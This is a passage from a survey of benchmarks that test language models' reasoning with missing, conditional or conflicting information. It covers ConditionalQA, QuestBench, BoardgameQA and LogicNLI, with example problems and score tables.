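| ETC | 63.1 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 2.5 |
| DocHopper | 64.9 | 49.1 | 42.0 | 3.1 |
| FiD | 64.2 | 48.0 | 45.2 | 4.7 |
| People | 91.4 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 48.3 |

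On yes/no questions, the best system beat always answering "yes" by less than three percentage points. All three systems got their best joint scores over the whole dataset when they named no conditions. They still scored a few points in the last column because some of those questions also have an answer without conditions. When Sun and colleagues tuned DocHopper for questions with conditional answers, its joint score on them rose only from 3.1% to 5.9%.

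People also found the conditions difficult, scoring only 48.3% in the last column even with full instructions and ten solved examples. Some of their errors may come from disagreement about which sentence on the page counts as the condition.

More recent scores are higher but cover less of the task. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) combined passages from the pages with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a language model extracted from them. With GPT-4o, the system reached an F1 score of 67.55 for its answers, with 83.10 on yes/no questions and 48.90 on questions with conditional answers. GPT-4o scored 34.72 overall without the pages, so it could not answer most of the questions from memory.

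These figures cover only the answers, not the conditions, and Verma and colleagues left out the 14 unanswerable questions in their test set, so a high score would not show that a model can tell Ann which facts her answer depends on. With only 63 conditional questions, small differences between systems are also unreliable.

### Leap-of-Thought: a fact the model may already know

In Leap-of-Thought, a model can supply the missing fact from general knowledge, which it can't do for the location of Ann's husband's funeral. Talmor and colleagues generated the problems from ConceptNet and WordNet, two databases of everyday facts and word meanings. To make the whale problem, their program combined the facts that a whale is a mammal and that mammals have belly buttons. It made false statements in a similar way, for example from the facts that a salmon is a fish and that fish don't have belly buttons.

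The researchers trained RoBERTa on about 31,000 examples and removed the category facts from half of them. Without these removals, the model answered "false" whenever a necessary category fact was missing. It had in effect learned the closed-world assumption, which gives the wrong answer in the whale example.

Three versions of the test show what the model could do with different information:

| Information about the whale | Accuracy (%) |
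|---|---|
| Neither the category nor the property | 65.2 |
| The property but not the category | 88.8 |
| Both | 99.7 |

The model combined two stated facts almost perfectly (last row). Its accuracy was about 11 points lower when it had to supply the category itself (middle row). Without either fact, it often got the answer wrong (first row).

To find out whether missing knowledge caused this drop, Talmor and colleagues asked the model to judge the category statements on their own, including false ones such as "a whale is a fish". The model got 99.7% of the main questions right when it judged all the relevant statements correctly, 70.0% when it judged some of them wrongly, and 13.0% when it judged all of them wrongly.

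For the 17% of category statements that the model had misjudged, they then added the correct facts to the problems. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. This removed about 85% of the errors, so most failures came from missing or mistaken knowledge, not faulty reasoning.

The model might sometimes have remembered that whales have belly buttons without reasoning about mammals, so Talmor and colleagues repeated the test with made-up properties, such as "a toucan is a group-1", which no model could have learned beforehand. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, at 95.0% when the model judged all the necessary background facts correctly and 7.1% when it judged them all wrongly. Adding the correct facts raised its overall accuracy from 76.9% to 94.1%.

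BoardgameQA also hides general knowledge, but Leap-of-Thought is especially useful for diagnosis because it tests the hidden fact, the reasoning and their combination separately.

### ENWN: writing the missing premise

A model can pass Leap-of-Thought without stating which fact it used. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) requires the model to write the fact down. Its dataset, Everyday Norms: Why Not? (ENWN), consists of 100 handwritten proofs about whether someone's action was appropriate. The proofs average 4.71 steps, each combining two statements.

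A program removes one premise, and the model gets the others along with the conclusion. A simple problem of this kind might look like this:

- **Premise:** Sam took his neighbour's ladder without asking.
- **Premise:** Stealing is wrong.
- **Conclusion:** It was wrong for Sam to take the ladder.

The missing premise is that taking a neighbour's property without asking is stealing. The model can write any sentence to fill the gap, and many different ones would complete the proof, whereas in ProofWriter's abduction task a program can try every fact that the theory's small vocabulary allows. The model could even offer the conclusion itself, and Sprague and colleagues admit that there is no easy way to rule this out.

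This freedom makes scoring difficult. The scorer measures how many words the model's sentence shares with the stored premise, and uses another language model to estimate how likely the sentence is to entail the premise. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two numbers, as F1 does, and requires a result of at least 0.7. A sentence with a perfect entailment score but a word overlap of only 0.5 gets 0.67 and fails.

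In one case, the missing premise was that you should not do something that harms someone else. The system wrote that a person who damages someone else should not have done so, and the scorer rejected it. The scorer can also accept premises it should reject. On EntailmentBank, an older set of proofs about school science, it accepted "acid rain is a pollutant" in place of "Acid rain causes water pollution". People who checked a sample of accepted premises agreed with 68% of those from one system and 82% of those from another.

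The table shows the percentage of missing premises that each system recovered on ENWN. Forward reasoning draws new conclusions from the premises, while backward reasoning starts from the final conclusion and works out what else is needed to prove it.

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Full proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reasoning only | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward and backward reasoning | 58 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
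| Forward and backward reasoning, with checks | 30 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One model that writes only the premise | 41 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |

The checks in the third row test each step in reverse. When the system proposes a premise, it must be able to derive the conclusion from that premise. These checks sharply reduced the number of recovered premises but improved the reasoning. In a sample of steps from the highest-ranked proofs, people judged 87.0% valid with the checks and 52.8% without them. A system with a low recovery score can therefore still reason soundly.

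A model can also recover a missing premise without being able to infer it. The model that writes only the premise recovered 56% of the missing premises in EntailmentBank. When Sprague and colleagues hid the conclusion, so that there was no logical way to know what was missing, it still recovered 32%. In one problem, the remaining premises were about the earth, the sun and the meaning of "revolving". The model wrote "The moon orbits the earth", which was exactly the missing premise, though none of the others mentioned the moon. It had apparently learned which sentences tend to appear together.

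All these systems used T5, a very old model with 3 billion parameters, so the scores don't measure how well current models perform. The scoring problem remains, because a better model could also use different words.

### QuestBench: choosing the right question

When the missing fact is specific to the problem, a model can't reliably recall or invent it. Li and colleagues therefore have the model choose a question from a list. The right question must settle the problem whatever the reply is. "Is Pavel a cellist?" doesn't do this under the open-world assumption. If the reply is "yes", he gets into the museum free, but if it is "no", he might still be another kind of musician.

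The part of QuestBench called Logic-Q adapts problems from SimpleLogic, the simplified relative of RuleTaker. Its program discards the original facts and keeps the rules. It then works backwards to find sets of facts that would prove the target statement and sets that would disprove it. Next, it looks for a proving set and a disproving set that differ only in whether one attribute is true. It withholds that attribute and checks that the remaining facts don't already settle the problem. A small example with two rules and one fact shows the result:

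- If Alice is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn.
- If Alice is stubborn, then she is strange.
- Alice is jittery.

To find out whether Alice is stubborn, the model should ask whether she is strange. If she is, the first rule makes her stubborn. If she isn't, she can't be stubborn, because under the second rule being stubborn would make her strange.

Planning-Q asks for the shortest way to rearrange blocks when the position of one block may be uncertain. The other two parts are school maths problems, written in words (GSM-Q) or as equations (GSME-Q), from which annotators removed a necessary value. The table shows the percentage of problems for which models chose a correct question when given no solved examples or instructions to reason step by step. The last row is for a simple search program that looks up to five steps ahead.

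| Model or program | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | Maths in words | Maths as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 84.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 86.8 | 96.7 |
| Search program | 80.6 | 27.2 | 100 | 100 |

These models are also old. The columns are hard to compare because a maths problem has between three and four options on average, while a Logic-Q problem has about 38.

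To test solving separately from asking the right question, Li and colleagues restored the missing facts and had the models solve the complete problems. GPT-4o solved at least one complete version of every Logic-Q problem but chose the right question for only 27.4% of them. Li and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for Logic-Q, because a complete problem has only two possible answers and one success among several versions was enough to count. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed this test on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems, although it chose the right question only 0.1% of the time. Planning-Q gives better evidence because a correct plan is hard to guess. GPT-4o chose the right question 33.4% of the time on the 2,275 planning problems it could solve when they were complete, compared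 with 24.5% on all the planning problems. So inability to solve the problems explains only a small part of GPT-4o's failures to choose the right question.

In another test, models could answer "not sure" when a problem lacked information. This was the right answer for 41.8% of the planning problems, but GPT-4o gave it for only 0.7%. Models that were better at noticing that information was missing were only slightly better at identifying what it was, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29 across the four parts.

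Choosing a question from a list is also easier than deciding during a conversation that one is needed. *When and What to Ask* (2026) therefore tests QuestBench's maths problems in a dialogue. It scores the model's final answer and records whether the model asks questions after it has all the information it needs.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

QuestBench tells models that they can ask a question. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when the prompt doesn't tell them that a problem is incomplete. It defines a missing-premise problem as one that has exactly one valid answer with the premise, but none or more than one without it.

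Their largest set contains 582 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A program removed one number from each, and people discarded any problem that was still solvable. In one of the original problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a total of 540 metres. Without the length of a sprint, the total is impossible to work out.

A model passed if it pointed out that information was missing and either declined to answer or asked for that information. The table shows how often models passed and their average response length in tokens.

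| Model | Passed (%) | Length, premise missing | Length, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.8 | 131 | 148 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0 | 5,024 | 1,896 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length handle missing premises worse than ordinary models. Most of those they tested did, but o1 did best of all, so long reasoning doesn't have to cause the problem. They suspect that the training rewarded correct answers without limiting length enough. In a small experiment, they trained an ordinary model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to incomplete problems, and it then wrote longer responses and pointed out gaps less often.

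The reasoning models usually did express doubt about whether an incomplete problem was solvable. GPT-4o checked their reasoning step by step and found such doubt in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, on average by about the second step, and in all of s1.1-32B's. These rates would be more informative alongside the rates for complete problems, since a model that expressed doubt about every problem would also score 100%. But the models almost never refused to answer a complete problem, so their responses did depend on whether the problem was complete.

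*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures detection and abstention separately. Its main figure is the share of detected gaps for which the model also declines to answer. Fan and colleagues' results imply that this share is at most 16.5/95.5, or about 17%, for DeepSeek-R1. Most of that model's failures therefore happened after it had expressed doubt. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also looks for such doubts, by having a language model label each sentence that mentions missing information, even if the sentence goes on to propose an assumption.

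*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts responses to 274 incomplete problems into five types: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption, declining, giving a conditional answer and asking for the fact. It treats the last two as more helpful than a general refusal. For the problem about James, a good conditional answer would be that he runs nine times the length of one sprint each week.

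The same failure occurs in multiple-choice tests. *RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary condition from finance questions so that none of the definite options follows. Models often chose one anyway, as if they had filled the gap with a default assumption. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that reasoning models asked for missing information less often as problems got harder. When they did ask, they usually asked for the right information, so their main weakness was failing to ask.

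### Which of the four can vary difficulty

Kazemi and colleagues correctly mark ConditionalQA "no" for automatic difficulty control, since people wrote the questions, the answers and the versions with a condition moved into the scenario.

They also mark ENWN "no", which is slightly strict. Sprague and colleagues' program cuts the handwritten proofs into smaller ones of a chosen depth, and the table shows how much harder depth two is than depth one. But the program can't produce a proof deeper than the ones people wrote.

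The partial mark for Leap-of-Thought fits its main task, where only the distractors vary. The paper's second task also varies how many facts are missing. For example, the model is told that the Beatles have four members, given the names of some of them and asked whether another person is a member. If all four are named, the answer must be "false". RoBERTa's accuracy was just under 60% when the problems named no members, about 90% when they named three quarters of them and 99.7% when they named them all.

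QuestBench is not in the comparison, but its logic and planning problems would get a "yes" because programs build them and calculate several measures of difficulty for each, so a tester can select harder ones. Some of these measures are more useful than others. On Planning-Q, o1-preview's accuracy had a correlation of 0.01 with search depth and −0.54 with the expected number of random guesses. On Logic-Q, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.41.

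## BoardgameQA: conflicting rules with stated priorities

BoardgameQA (2023) states priorities that settle every conflict between its rules. In contrast, ConditionalQA's page about funeral payments contains a general rule and an exception but doesn't state which has priority. BoardgameQA also leaves general knowledge unstated, as Leap-of-Thought does, and the answer to a third of its questions is "unknown".

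### Facts, rules and priorities

Kazemi and colleagues build each problem as a defeasible theory (F, R, O), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules, and O is a list of priorities between pairs of rules. When two rules lead to opposite conclusions, the conclusion of the higher-priority rule stands. A stated fact always overrides a conclusion derived from a rule.

The problems describe an imaginary board game played by animals. The paper's main example, slightly reworded, is:

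- **Facts:** The frog has $81 and a knife. The lion has $48. The dog has $3.
- **Rule 1:** If the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields.
- **Rule 2:** An animal that attacks the cat's fields does not build a power plant near them.
- **Priority:** Rule 2 has priority over Rule 1.

The question is whether the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields. The lion and the dog together have $48 + $3 = $51, which is less than $81, so Rule 1 applies. Rule 2 would override it, but nothing shows that the frog attacks the cat's fields. Rule 1's conclusion therefore stands, and the label is "proved". The proof has one hop, and the knife is a distractor.

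Small changes to the problem produce the other two labels:

| The frog's money | Does the frog attack the cat's fields? | Rule with priority | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 | Not stated | Rule 2 | Proved |
| $81 | Yes | Rule 2 | Disproved |
| $81 | Yes | Rule 1 | Proved |
| $50 | Not stated | Rule 2 | Unknown |

In the second row, a new fact overturns an answer that was correct without it. This can't happen in classical logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. In the last row, $50 is less than $51, so neither rule applies and the theory contains no evidence either way.

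BoardgameQA mixes the two conventions for missing facts. The solver treats Rule 2 as inactive because it can't prove that the frog is attacking the cat's fields, even though the frog might be. This resembles the closed-world assumption. But if the question were whether the frog attacks the fields, the right answer would be "unknown", as under the open-world assumption. The problem texts printed in the paper don't explain this mix, but the solved examples in the models' prompts illustrate it.

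### Two types of conflict

Suppose that rule r leads to the conclusion z and rule r′ leads to its opposite. Kazemi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which z can win:

- **Type 1:** r has priority over r′, and the conditions of r hold.
- **Type 2:** r′ has priority over r, the conditions of r hold, and at least one condition of r′ can't be proved.

In a Type 1 conflict, a solver can ignore the weaker rule. A Type 2 conflict requires more work, because the weaker rule's conclusion holds only if the stronger rule doesn't apply. The solver has to show that at least one of the stronger rule's conditions can't be proved. The frog problem is a Type 2 conflict.

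One of the paper's other examples shows how this can go wrong. A bee has $9, a shark has $48, a vampire is in Cape Town, and a dragon leaves the liger's houses. The question is whether the vampire disarms the bulldog, and there are three rules:

1. If the vampire has more money than the shark and the bee combined, it disarms the bulldog.
2. If any animal leaves the liger's houses, the vampire does not disarm the bulldog.
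3. If the vampire is in France, it disarms the bulldog.

Rules 1 and 3 both have priority over Rule 2. The problem doesn't state how much money the vampire has, so Rule 1 doesn't apply. Rule 3 doesn't apply either, because Cape Town is not in France. Rule 2 does apply, because of the dragon, so the right label is "disproved".

PaLM 540B, a large Google language model from 2022, answered "proved". Its explanation relied on the assumption that the vampire had enough money for Rule 1. It also included the false claim that Rule 2 didn't apply, which would have been unnecessary if Rule 1 had applied.

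### How the generator builds a problem

The program starts from the statement it wants to make provable and works backwards, much like CLUTRR's generator:

1. It chooses a statement, such as "the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields", and a depth d.
2. If d is 0, it adds the statement to the facts and stops.
3. Otherwise, it adds a rule that has the statement as its conclusion.
4. With a set probability, it also adds a rule with the opposite conclusion. A second probability decides the type of conflict. For Type 1, the original rule gets priority, and some or all of the new rule's conditions will hold. For Type 2, the new rule gets priority, and all but one of its conditions will hold.
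5. It treats each condition that should hold as a new statement and repeats the procedure with depth d − 1.

In the preprint by Kazemi and colleagues, step 4 of the algorithm gives both rules the same conclusion, which would not create a conflict. The final version corrects this.

A third probability controls how often the program leaves out knowledge the model needs. In the frog problem, the program could have stated that the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined. It gave the three amounts instead, so the model has to do the addition. Other problems depend on which country a city is in, when a historical event took place or whether two names start with the same letter. Some require geometry, such as working out that a ball with a radius of 28 inches fits in a box measuring 58.4 by 61.5 by 59.6 inches because its diameter is 56 inches.

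The program hides knowledge only at the final step, where it adds facts. Hiding knowledge earlier in the proof would require rules with conclusions such as "the dog is named Paco", which would sound unnatural.

Much of this "incomplete information" is therefore arithmetic or spelling, and none of it is a missing fact about the game, such as how much money the vampire has. The published comparison's "yes" for incomplete information is still correct, because many problems also require outside knowledge, such as where Montreal is.

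The procedure produces only "proved" problems. To make a "disproved" one, the program negates the question. To make an "unknown" one, it changes the theory at random until a solver can neither prove nor disprove the statement in the question. These changes may alter an action, negate a positive statement, replace a fact or reverse a priority.

Many "unknown" problems should therefore closely resemble solvable ones. The frog problem with $50 still has all the relevant animals and rules, and only the sum differs.

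The generator also has to prevent conflicts that the priorities don't settle. It uses different animals in separate branches of the proof, so that a conclusion in one branch can't undermine a conclusion in another. The solver then checks that the finished theory gives the intended answer.

### The experiments of 2023

Kazemi and colleagues made a separate dataset for each combination of settings, with 1,000 problems for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing is right about 33% of the time. The test problems use different animals, actions and sentence templates from the training problems, and include some new kinds of hidden knowledge.

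The next table shows results for depths one to three as percentages, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. BERT was trained to give only a label, while T5, another Google model, was trained to write a proof first. PaLM 62B used prompt tuning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before each problem. PaLM 540B had no special training and was given three solved examples.

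| Model | All problems: depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | "Unknown" problems: depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 66.0 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 44.1 | 24.3 | 31.9 |
| T5 XXL | 92.2 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 95.5 | 49.8 | 26.4 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt-tuned | 85.6 | 67.4 | 58.8 | 80.5 | 58.9 | 0.6 |
| PaLM 540B, three examples | 53.7 | 54.1 | 48.5 | 14.7 | 18.0 | 26.1 |

Trained models had done far better on problems without conflicts, such as those in RuleTaker. On BoardgameQA, BERT's accuracy was already close to chance on problems that took two steps of reasoning.

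The two models trained to write proofs had particular trouble with "unknown" at greater depth. At depth three, prompt-tuned PaLM answered "unknown" on only two of the 333 problems where that was correct. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't check every possible proof, so they started one that might not succeed.

For the other experiments, they kept the depth at two and varied one setting at a time:

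| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a conflict at each step | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Every model did worse as conflicts became more common |
| Type of conflict | Mostly Type 1, an even mix, mostly Type 2 | Models did slightly better with mostly Type 1 |
| Probability of hidden knowledge | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | BERT and T5 did worse as it rose, while both PaLM models changed little |
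| Distractors added at each step | 0, 1, 2 | Trained models coped with one but did much worse with two, while PaLM 540B declined slightly |

The result for conflict types makes sense, because Type 2 requires an extra check. But the paper describes the setting inconsistently, even in the final version. In the algorithm, the setting is the probability of a Type 1 conflict, so 0.2 should produce mostly Type 2. In the description of the experiment, 0.2 gave mostly Type 1 and 0.8 mostly Type 2. The simplest explanation is that the paper lists the values in the wrong order. If the labels on the results are wrong instead, the models found Type 1 harder. Checking the released problems could settle this, since they include which rule has priority in each conflict.

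The difference was also small. Most of the results come from a single run, and when Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT ten times on each dataset, the standard deviation of its scores ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

BoardgameQA also checked the proofs behind correct "proved" and "disproved" answers. One automatic measure compared the rules a model used with those in the stored proof, and another did the same for the conflicts it resolved. All the models chose the rules fairly well. PaLM 540B was poor at resolving conflicts, and the trained models were much better at it.

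In one case, PaLM 540B gave the right label although its proof had two faults. The final rule required that a cougar negotiate a deal with a badger and that a pelican shout at the badger, but the model proved only the first condition. It then resolved a supposed conflict between this rule and another, though the two didn't contradict each other.

### Six to eight hops in BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) is a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, one of which uses BoardgameQA problems with depths of six to eight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.5% on this task, OpenAI's o3-mini 53.0% and GPT-4o 41.0%. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

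Each task in the collection was made harder until two reference models, one general-purpose and one trained to reason at length, both scored below 70%. The difficulty therefore reflects those two models' weaknesses at the time, so it is unfair to compare their scores with those of other models.

The task has only 200 questions, so small differences in score mean little. GPT-4o scored 41.0% in the original test and 37.5% in an August 2025 repeat listed in Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a difference of seven correct answers.

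### Too many "unknown" answers

GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 82.4% of the questions, although only a third had that label. It could therefore have scored at most 50.9%, by recognising every "unknown" problem (33.3%) and being right whenever it chose another label (17.6%).

In 2023, prompt-tuned PaLM made the opposite mistake and almost never answered "unknown" at depth three. PaLM and GPT-4o may both have failed to complete the search for a proof. PaLM had been trained to write proofs and produced one anyway, while GPT-4o may have treated its failure to find one as evidence that none existed. GPT-5.4 showed a similar tendency on QMFOL when it wasn't reasoning at length.

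The mixture of conventions in BoardgameQA could also contribute. A model that applied the open-world assumption throughout would conclude that the frog might be attacking the cat's fields, so Rule 2 might apply. It would answer "unknown" to the original frog problem and to many others that depend on a Type 2 conflict. With the default settings from 2023, half the steps contain a conflict and half of those conflicts are Type 2, so a seven-step proof has an 87% chance of containing at least one Type 2 conflict (1 − 0.75⁷).

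A tester could check this explanation by using only Type 1 conflicts. GPT-4o's overuse of "unknown" should fall sharply on these problems if the open-world assumption is the cause, and fall less if the model is failing to complete long proofs.

Kazemi and colleagues had already tried removing the "unknown" problems in 2023, leaving only "proved" and "disproved". The models showed mostly the same pattern of results, so "unknown" was not the only source of difficulty. In this version, the program always added a conflicting rule at the first step so that a model couldn't guess the label from a single relevant rule. PrOntoQA's sentence about herbivorous snails serves the same purpose.

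### Scores in 2026

Small models can now solve most of the original problems. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, tested 12 model configurations on 1,500 BoardgameQA questions, taken equally from 15 versions of the dataset. They also introduced a harder benchmark of their own. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on both for eight of the configurations:

| Model | BoardgameQA | ArgGYM |
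|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.5 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.8 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 78.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.2 | 3.8 |

All of these models have downloadable weights, and the comparison doesn't include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Scores still reach 96.5%, so BoardgameQA has little room left to distinguish strong models. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, since Qwen3.5-4B did slightly better than the 27-billion-parameter model from the same series, and the smallest Gemma model beat the next larger one.

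Deveci and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B on the full dataset, with 1,000 questions for each version. This makes it possible to repeat the 2023 comparisons with a much better model:

| Setting | Easier version | Accuracy (%) | Harder version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | One hop | 96.0 | Three hops | 88.9 |
| Conflicts | None | 96.9 | Probability of 0.8 | 91.5 |
| Type of conflict | "Easy" | 94.1 | "Difficult" | 91.2 |
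| Distractors | One per step | 93.3 | Two per step | 90.2 |
| Hidden knowledge | Probability of 0.2 | 92.5 | Probability of 0.8 | 92.3 |

The error rate still rises with depth, from 4.0% at one hop to 11.1% at three, and with conflicts, from 3.1% with none to 8.5% with many. Hidden knowledge makes no measurable difference, so this small model evidently has the general knowledge and arithmetic it needs.

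Its accuracy was similar when "unknown" wasn't a possible label, at 94.1%, 91.5% and 90.2% for one, two and three hops. Overuse of "unknown" can't explain most of its remaining errors on those problems.

Qwen3.5-4B scored 85.5% on the BIG-Bench Extra Hard version, ten points above DeepSeek-R1's result from 2025. It could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, which helps with long proofs. Both sets of problems were already public, so some of the improvement might come from training on them.

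### When the conflict is already ranked

BoardgameQA tests whether a model can apply a given ranking of rules, but not whether it can work out the ranking itself. Kazemi and colleagues introduce the dataset with a more realistic example. A notice dated 20 April 2022 says that travellers from one country to another need a negative Covid-19 test, and a notice dated 27 April exempts people who are staying for less than a month. The reader has to infer that the later notice probably replaces the earlier one. In BoardgameQA, the rules have no dates or sources, and the problem states which rule has priority.

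The priorities also settle every conflict. If the frog had $81 and attacked the cat's fields, and neither rule had priority, Rule 1 would support building the power plant and Rule 2 would oppose it. None of the three labels would describe this well, and the closest, "unknown", would then cover both conflicting and missing evidence. Kazemi and colleagues also suggest extending the dataset to conflicting facts and to conflicts with more than two sides, such as one rule placing a dog in Canada and another in Australia.

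ArgGYM has more complicated conflicts. Its problems are mostly symbolic, and a program computes which conclusions survive when arguments attack one another. An argument can attack a premise, a conclusion or the use of a rule. Some tasks require the model to change the theory so that a particular claim survives or is defeated.

When two rules conflict, BoardgameQA always compares them directly, as in last-link comparison, which uses only the final rule in each argument. Weakest-link comparison can give a different answer. Suppose rule A implies that the frog is angry, rule B implies that an angry frog attacks the dog, and rule C implies that the frog does not attack the dog. B has priority over C, and C has priority over A. Under last-link comparison, B beats C, so the frog attacks. Weakest-link comparison can treat the argument for attacking as only as strong as A, in which case C wins.

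Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the main ArgGYM test, solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. The two sets contain different theories, so the method of comparing arguments may not explain the whole gap. But Deveci and colleagues also tested a trained version of Qwen3.5-4B on the same theories under both methods, in a task about which claims are accepted. Its accuracy on theories written for last-link comparison fell from 55.0% to 30.0% when it had to use weakest-link comparison.

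Training the model on newly generated ArgGYM problems raised its success rate on held-out ArgGYM problems from 20.4% to 53.3%, but raised its BoardgameQA score only from 92.8% to 93.9%. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on three-hop problems and fell by 1.2 points on one-hop problems. The overall gain was small partly because the model had already solved most of BoardgameQA. The two benchmarks also test partly different skills, and most of the improvement on ArgGYM was on tasks that involved changing a theory.

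BoardgameQA's language is another limitation. Its problems are longer and use more varied words than those in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, but the sentences still come from templates. Some are worded oddly enough to make the problems harder to understand, such as rules that begin with a question and answer it with "Then". The rules also cover subjects people seldom write about, such as animals taking over one another's emperors, so a good score is limited evidence that a model can handle conflicts between real documents.

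The effects of the generator's settings are also hard to separate. A conflict adds a rule and may add facts that support some of its conditions. Suppose that every rule has two conditions and all conflicts are Type 2. A two-hop problem without conflicts then needs 2² = 4 facts. If the probability of conflict is 0.8, each step has an average of 2.8 conditions to support, which gives about 2.8² = 7.8 facts. The extra facts make the text longer, and many are distractors because they support a rule that never applies.

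The fall in accuracy as conflicts increase may therefore be partly due to longer texts and more distractors. A fairer comparison would change only whether the second rule contradicts the first. In the frog example, Rule 2 could state that an animal that attacks the cat's fields does not build a castle there. The problem would be about as long and have the same answer, but there would be no conflict to resolve.

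## LogicNLI, LogiConBench and the Logic Chain test: statements that cannot all be true

BoardgameQA's priorities settle every conflict, so each question still has one right answer. Other tests contain conflicting statements but give no way to choose between them. Their designers have made very different decisions about what a model should answer.

### A label for paradox

LogicNLI has a separate label, "Paradox", for premises that prove both a statement and its negation. Tian and colleagues illustrate it with a theory that begins with one fact and three rules, slightly reworded here:

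- Anna is static.
- Static or large people are clever.
- If anyone is clever, then Bob is not good.
- Anyone who is not good is round.

In one example, Anna is static, which implies that she is clever. That implies that Bob is not good, which in turn implies that he is round. The statement "Bob is round" has the label "Entailment". Adding the fact "Bob is not round" changes the label to "Paradox", and a model needs three hops to find the conflict.

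In classical logic, the new fact would make every statement about this theory a paradox. LogicNLI avoids this by counting only proofs that go from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. "Bob is clever" stays "Neutral" because no such proof leads to it or its negation.

This restriction also excludes some ordinary reasoning. If Bob is not round, he must be good, so nobody is clever, including Anna. A solver that accepted these backward steps would label "Anna is clever" a paradox, but under LogicNLI's restriction it is entailed. A model that reasons correctly by classical standards could therefore be marked wrong unless it learns the restriction from the training problems.

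The four labels are equally common. For comparison, Tian and colleagues also made a version without "Paradox". The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model or group | With "Paradox", up to 5 hops | With "Paradox", 6–10 hops | Without "Paradox", up to 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| BERT | 55.9 | 31.6 | 73.1 |
| XLNet | 65.4 | 43.0 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa | 68.3 | 49.9 | 80.7 |
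| Students | 77.5 | – | – |

Tian and colleagues argue that "Paradox" makes shortcuts less useful, because a model has to look for two proofs instead of one. They tested this on six-hop problems by checking whether a model that gave the right answer also judged every intermediate conclusion correctly. RoBERTa did so 53.1% of the time after training with "Paradox", but 0.9% after training without it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the problems with "Paradox" have 24 sentences and the others have 15.

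The paper doesn't give a separate score for "Paradox", so the published scores can't show how well the models detect contradictions. A model that never recognised a paradox could still score 75% by getting everything else right, which is more than any of the three models scored.

LogicNLI's multi-hop paradoxes are two years older than BoardgameQA, but Kazemi and colleagues left LogicNLI out of the comparison in their BoardgameQA paper. It would get a "yes" for contradictory information and a "no" for incomplete information, because the model never has to supply missing premises. "Partial" would be fair for automatic difficulty control, because a program generates the logic and controls the number of hops but people revised the English sentences.

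### Listing every possible combination

*LogiConBench*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests consistency directly. In its main task, a model reads two to five statements and lists every combination of truth values they could have together. Classical logic gives a definite answer, so the task needs no special convention for contradictions.

A program creates the statements by growing a graph. It starts with a simple statement, p, and adds "not p", "p and q" and "p or q", choosing q from a list of eight simple statements. The graph's edges record logical relations between the statements, such as that "p and q" implies p, or that exactly one of p and "not p" is true. The program can expand each new statement in the same way, so the graph can grow indefinitely.

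The program makes a problem by picking several statements and finding the shortest route through the graph that connects them. Depth here means the length of a route through the graph, not the number of steps in a proof. The graphs reach a depth of 32, but the program picks statements within a distance of six because statements further apart rarely limit one another. Testers can make problems harder by choosing more statements or longer routes. The average share of complete lists that GPT-5 got right rose from about 34% to 58% on the problems with the shortest routes.

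The following three statements have the same logical form as an example in the paper's appendix:

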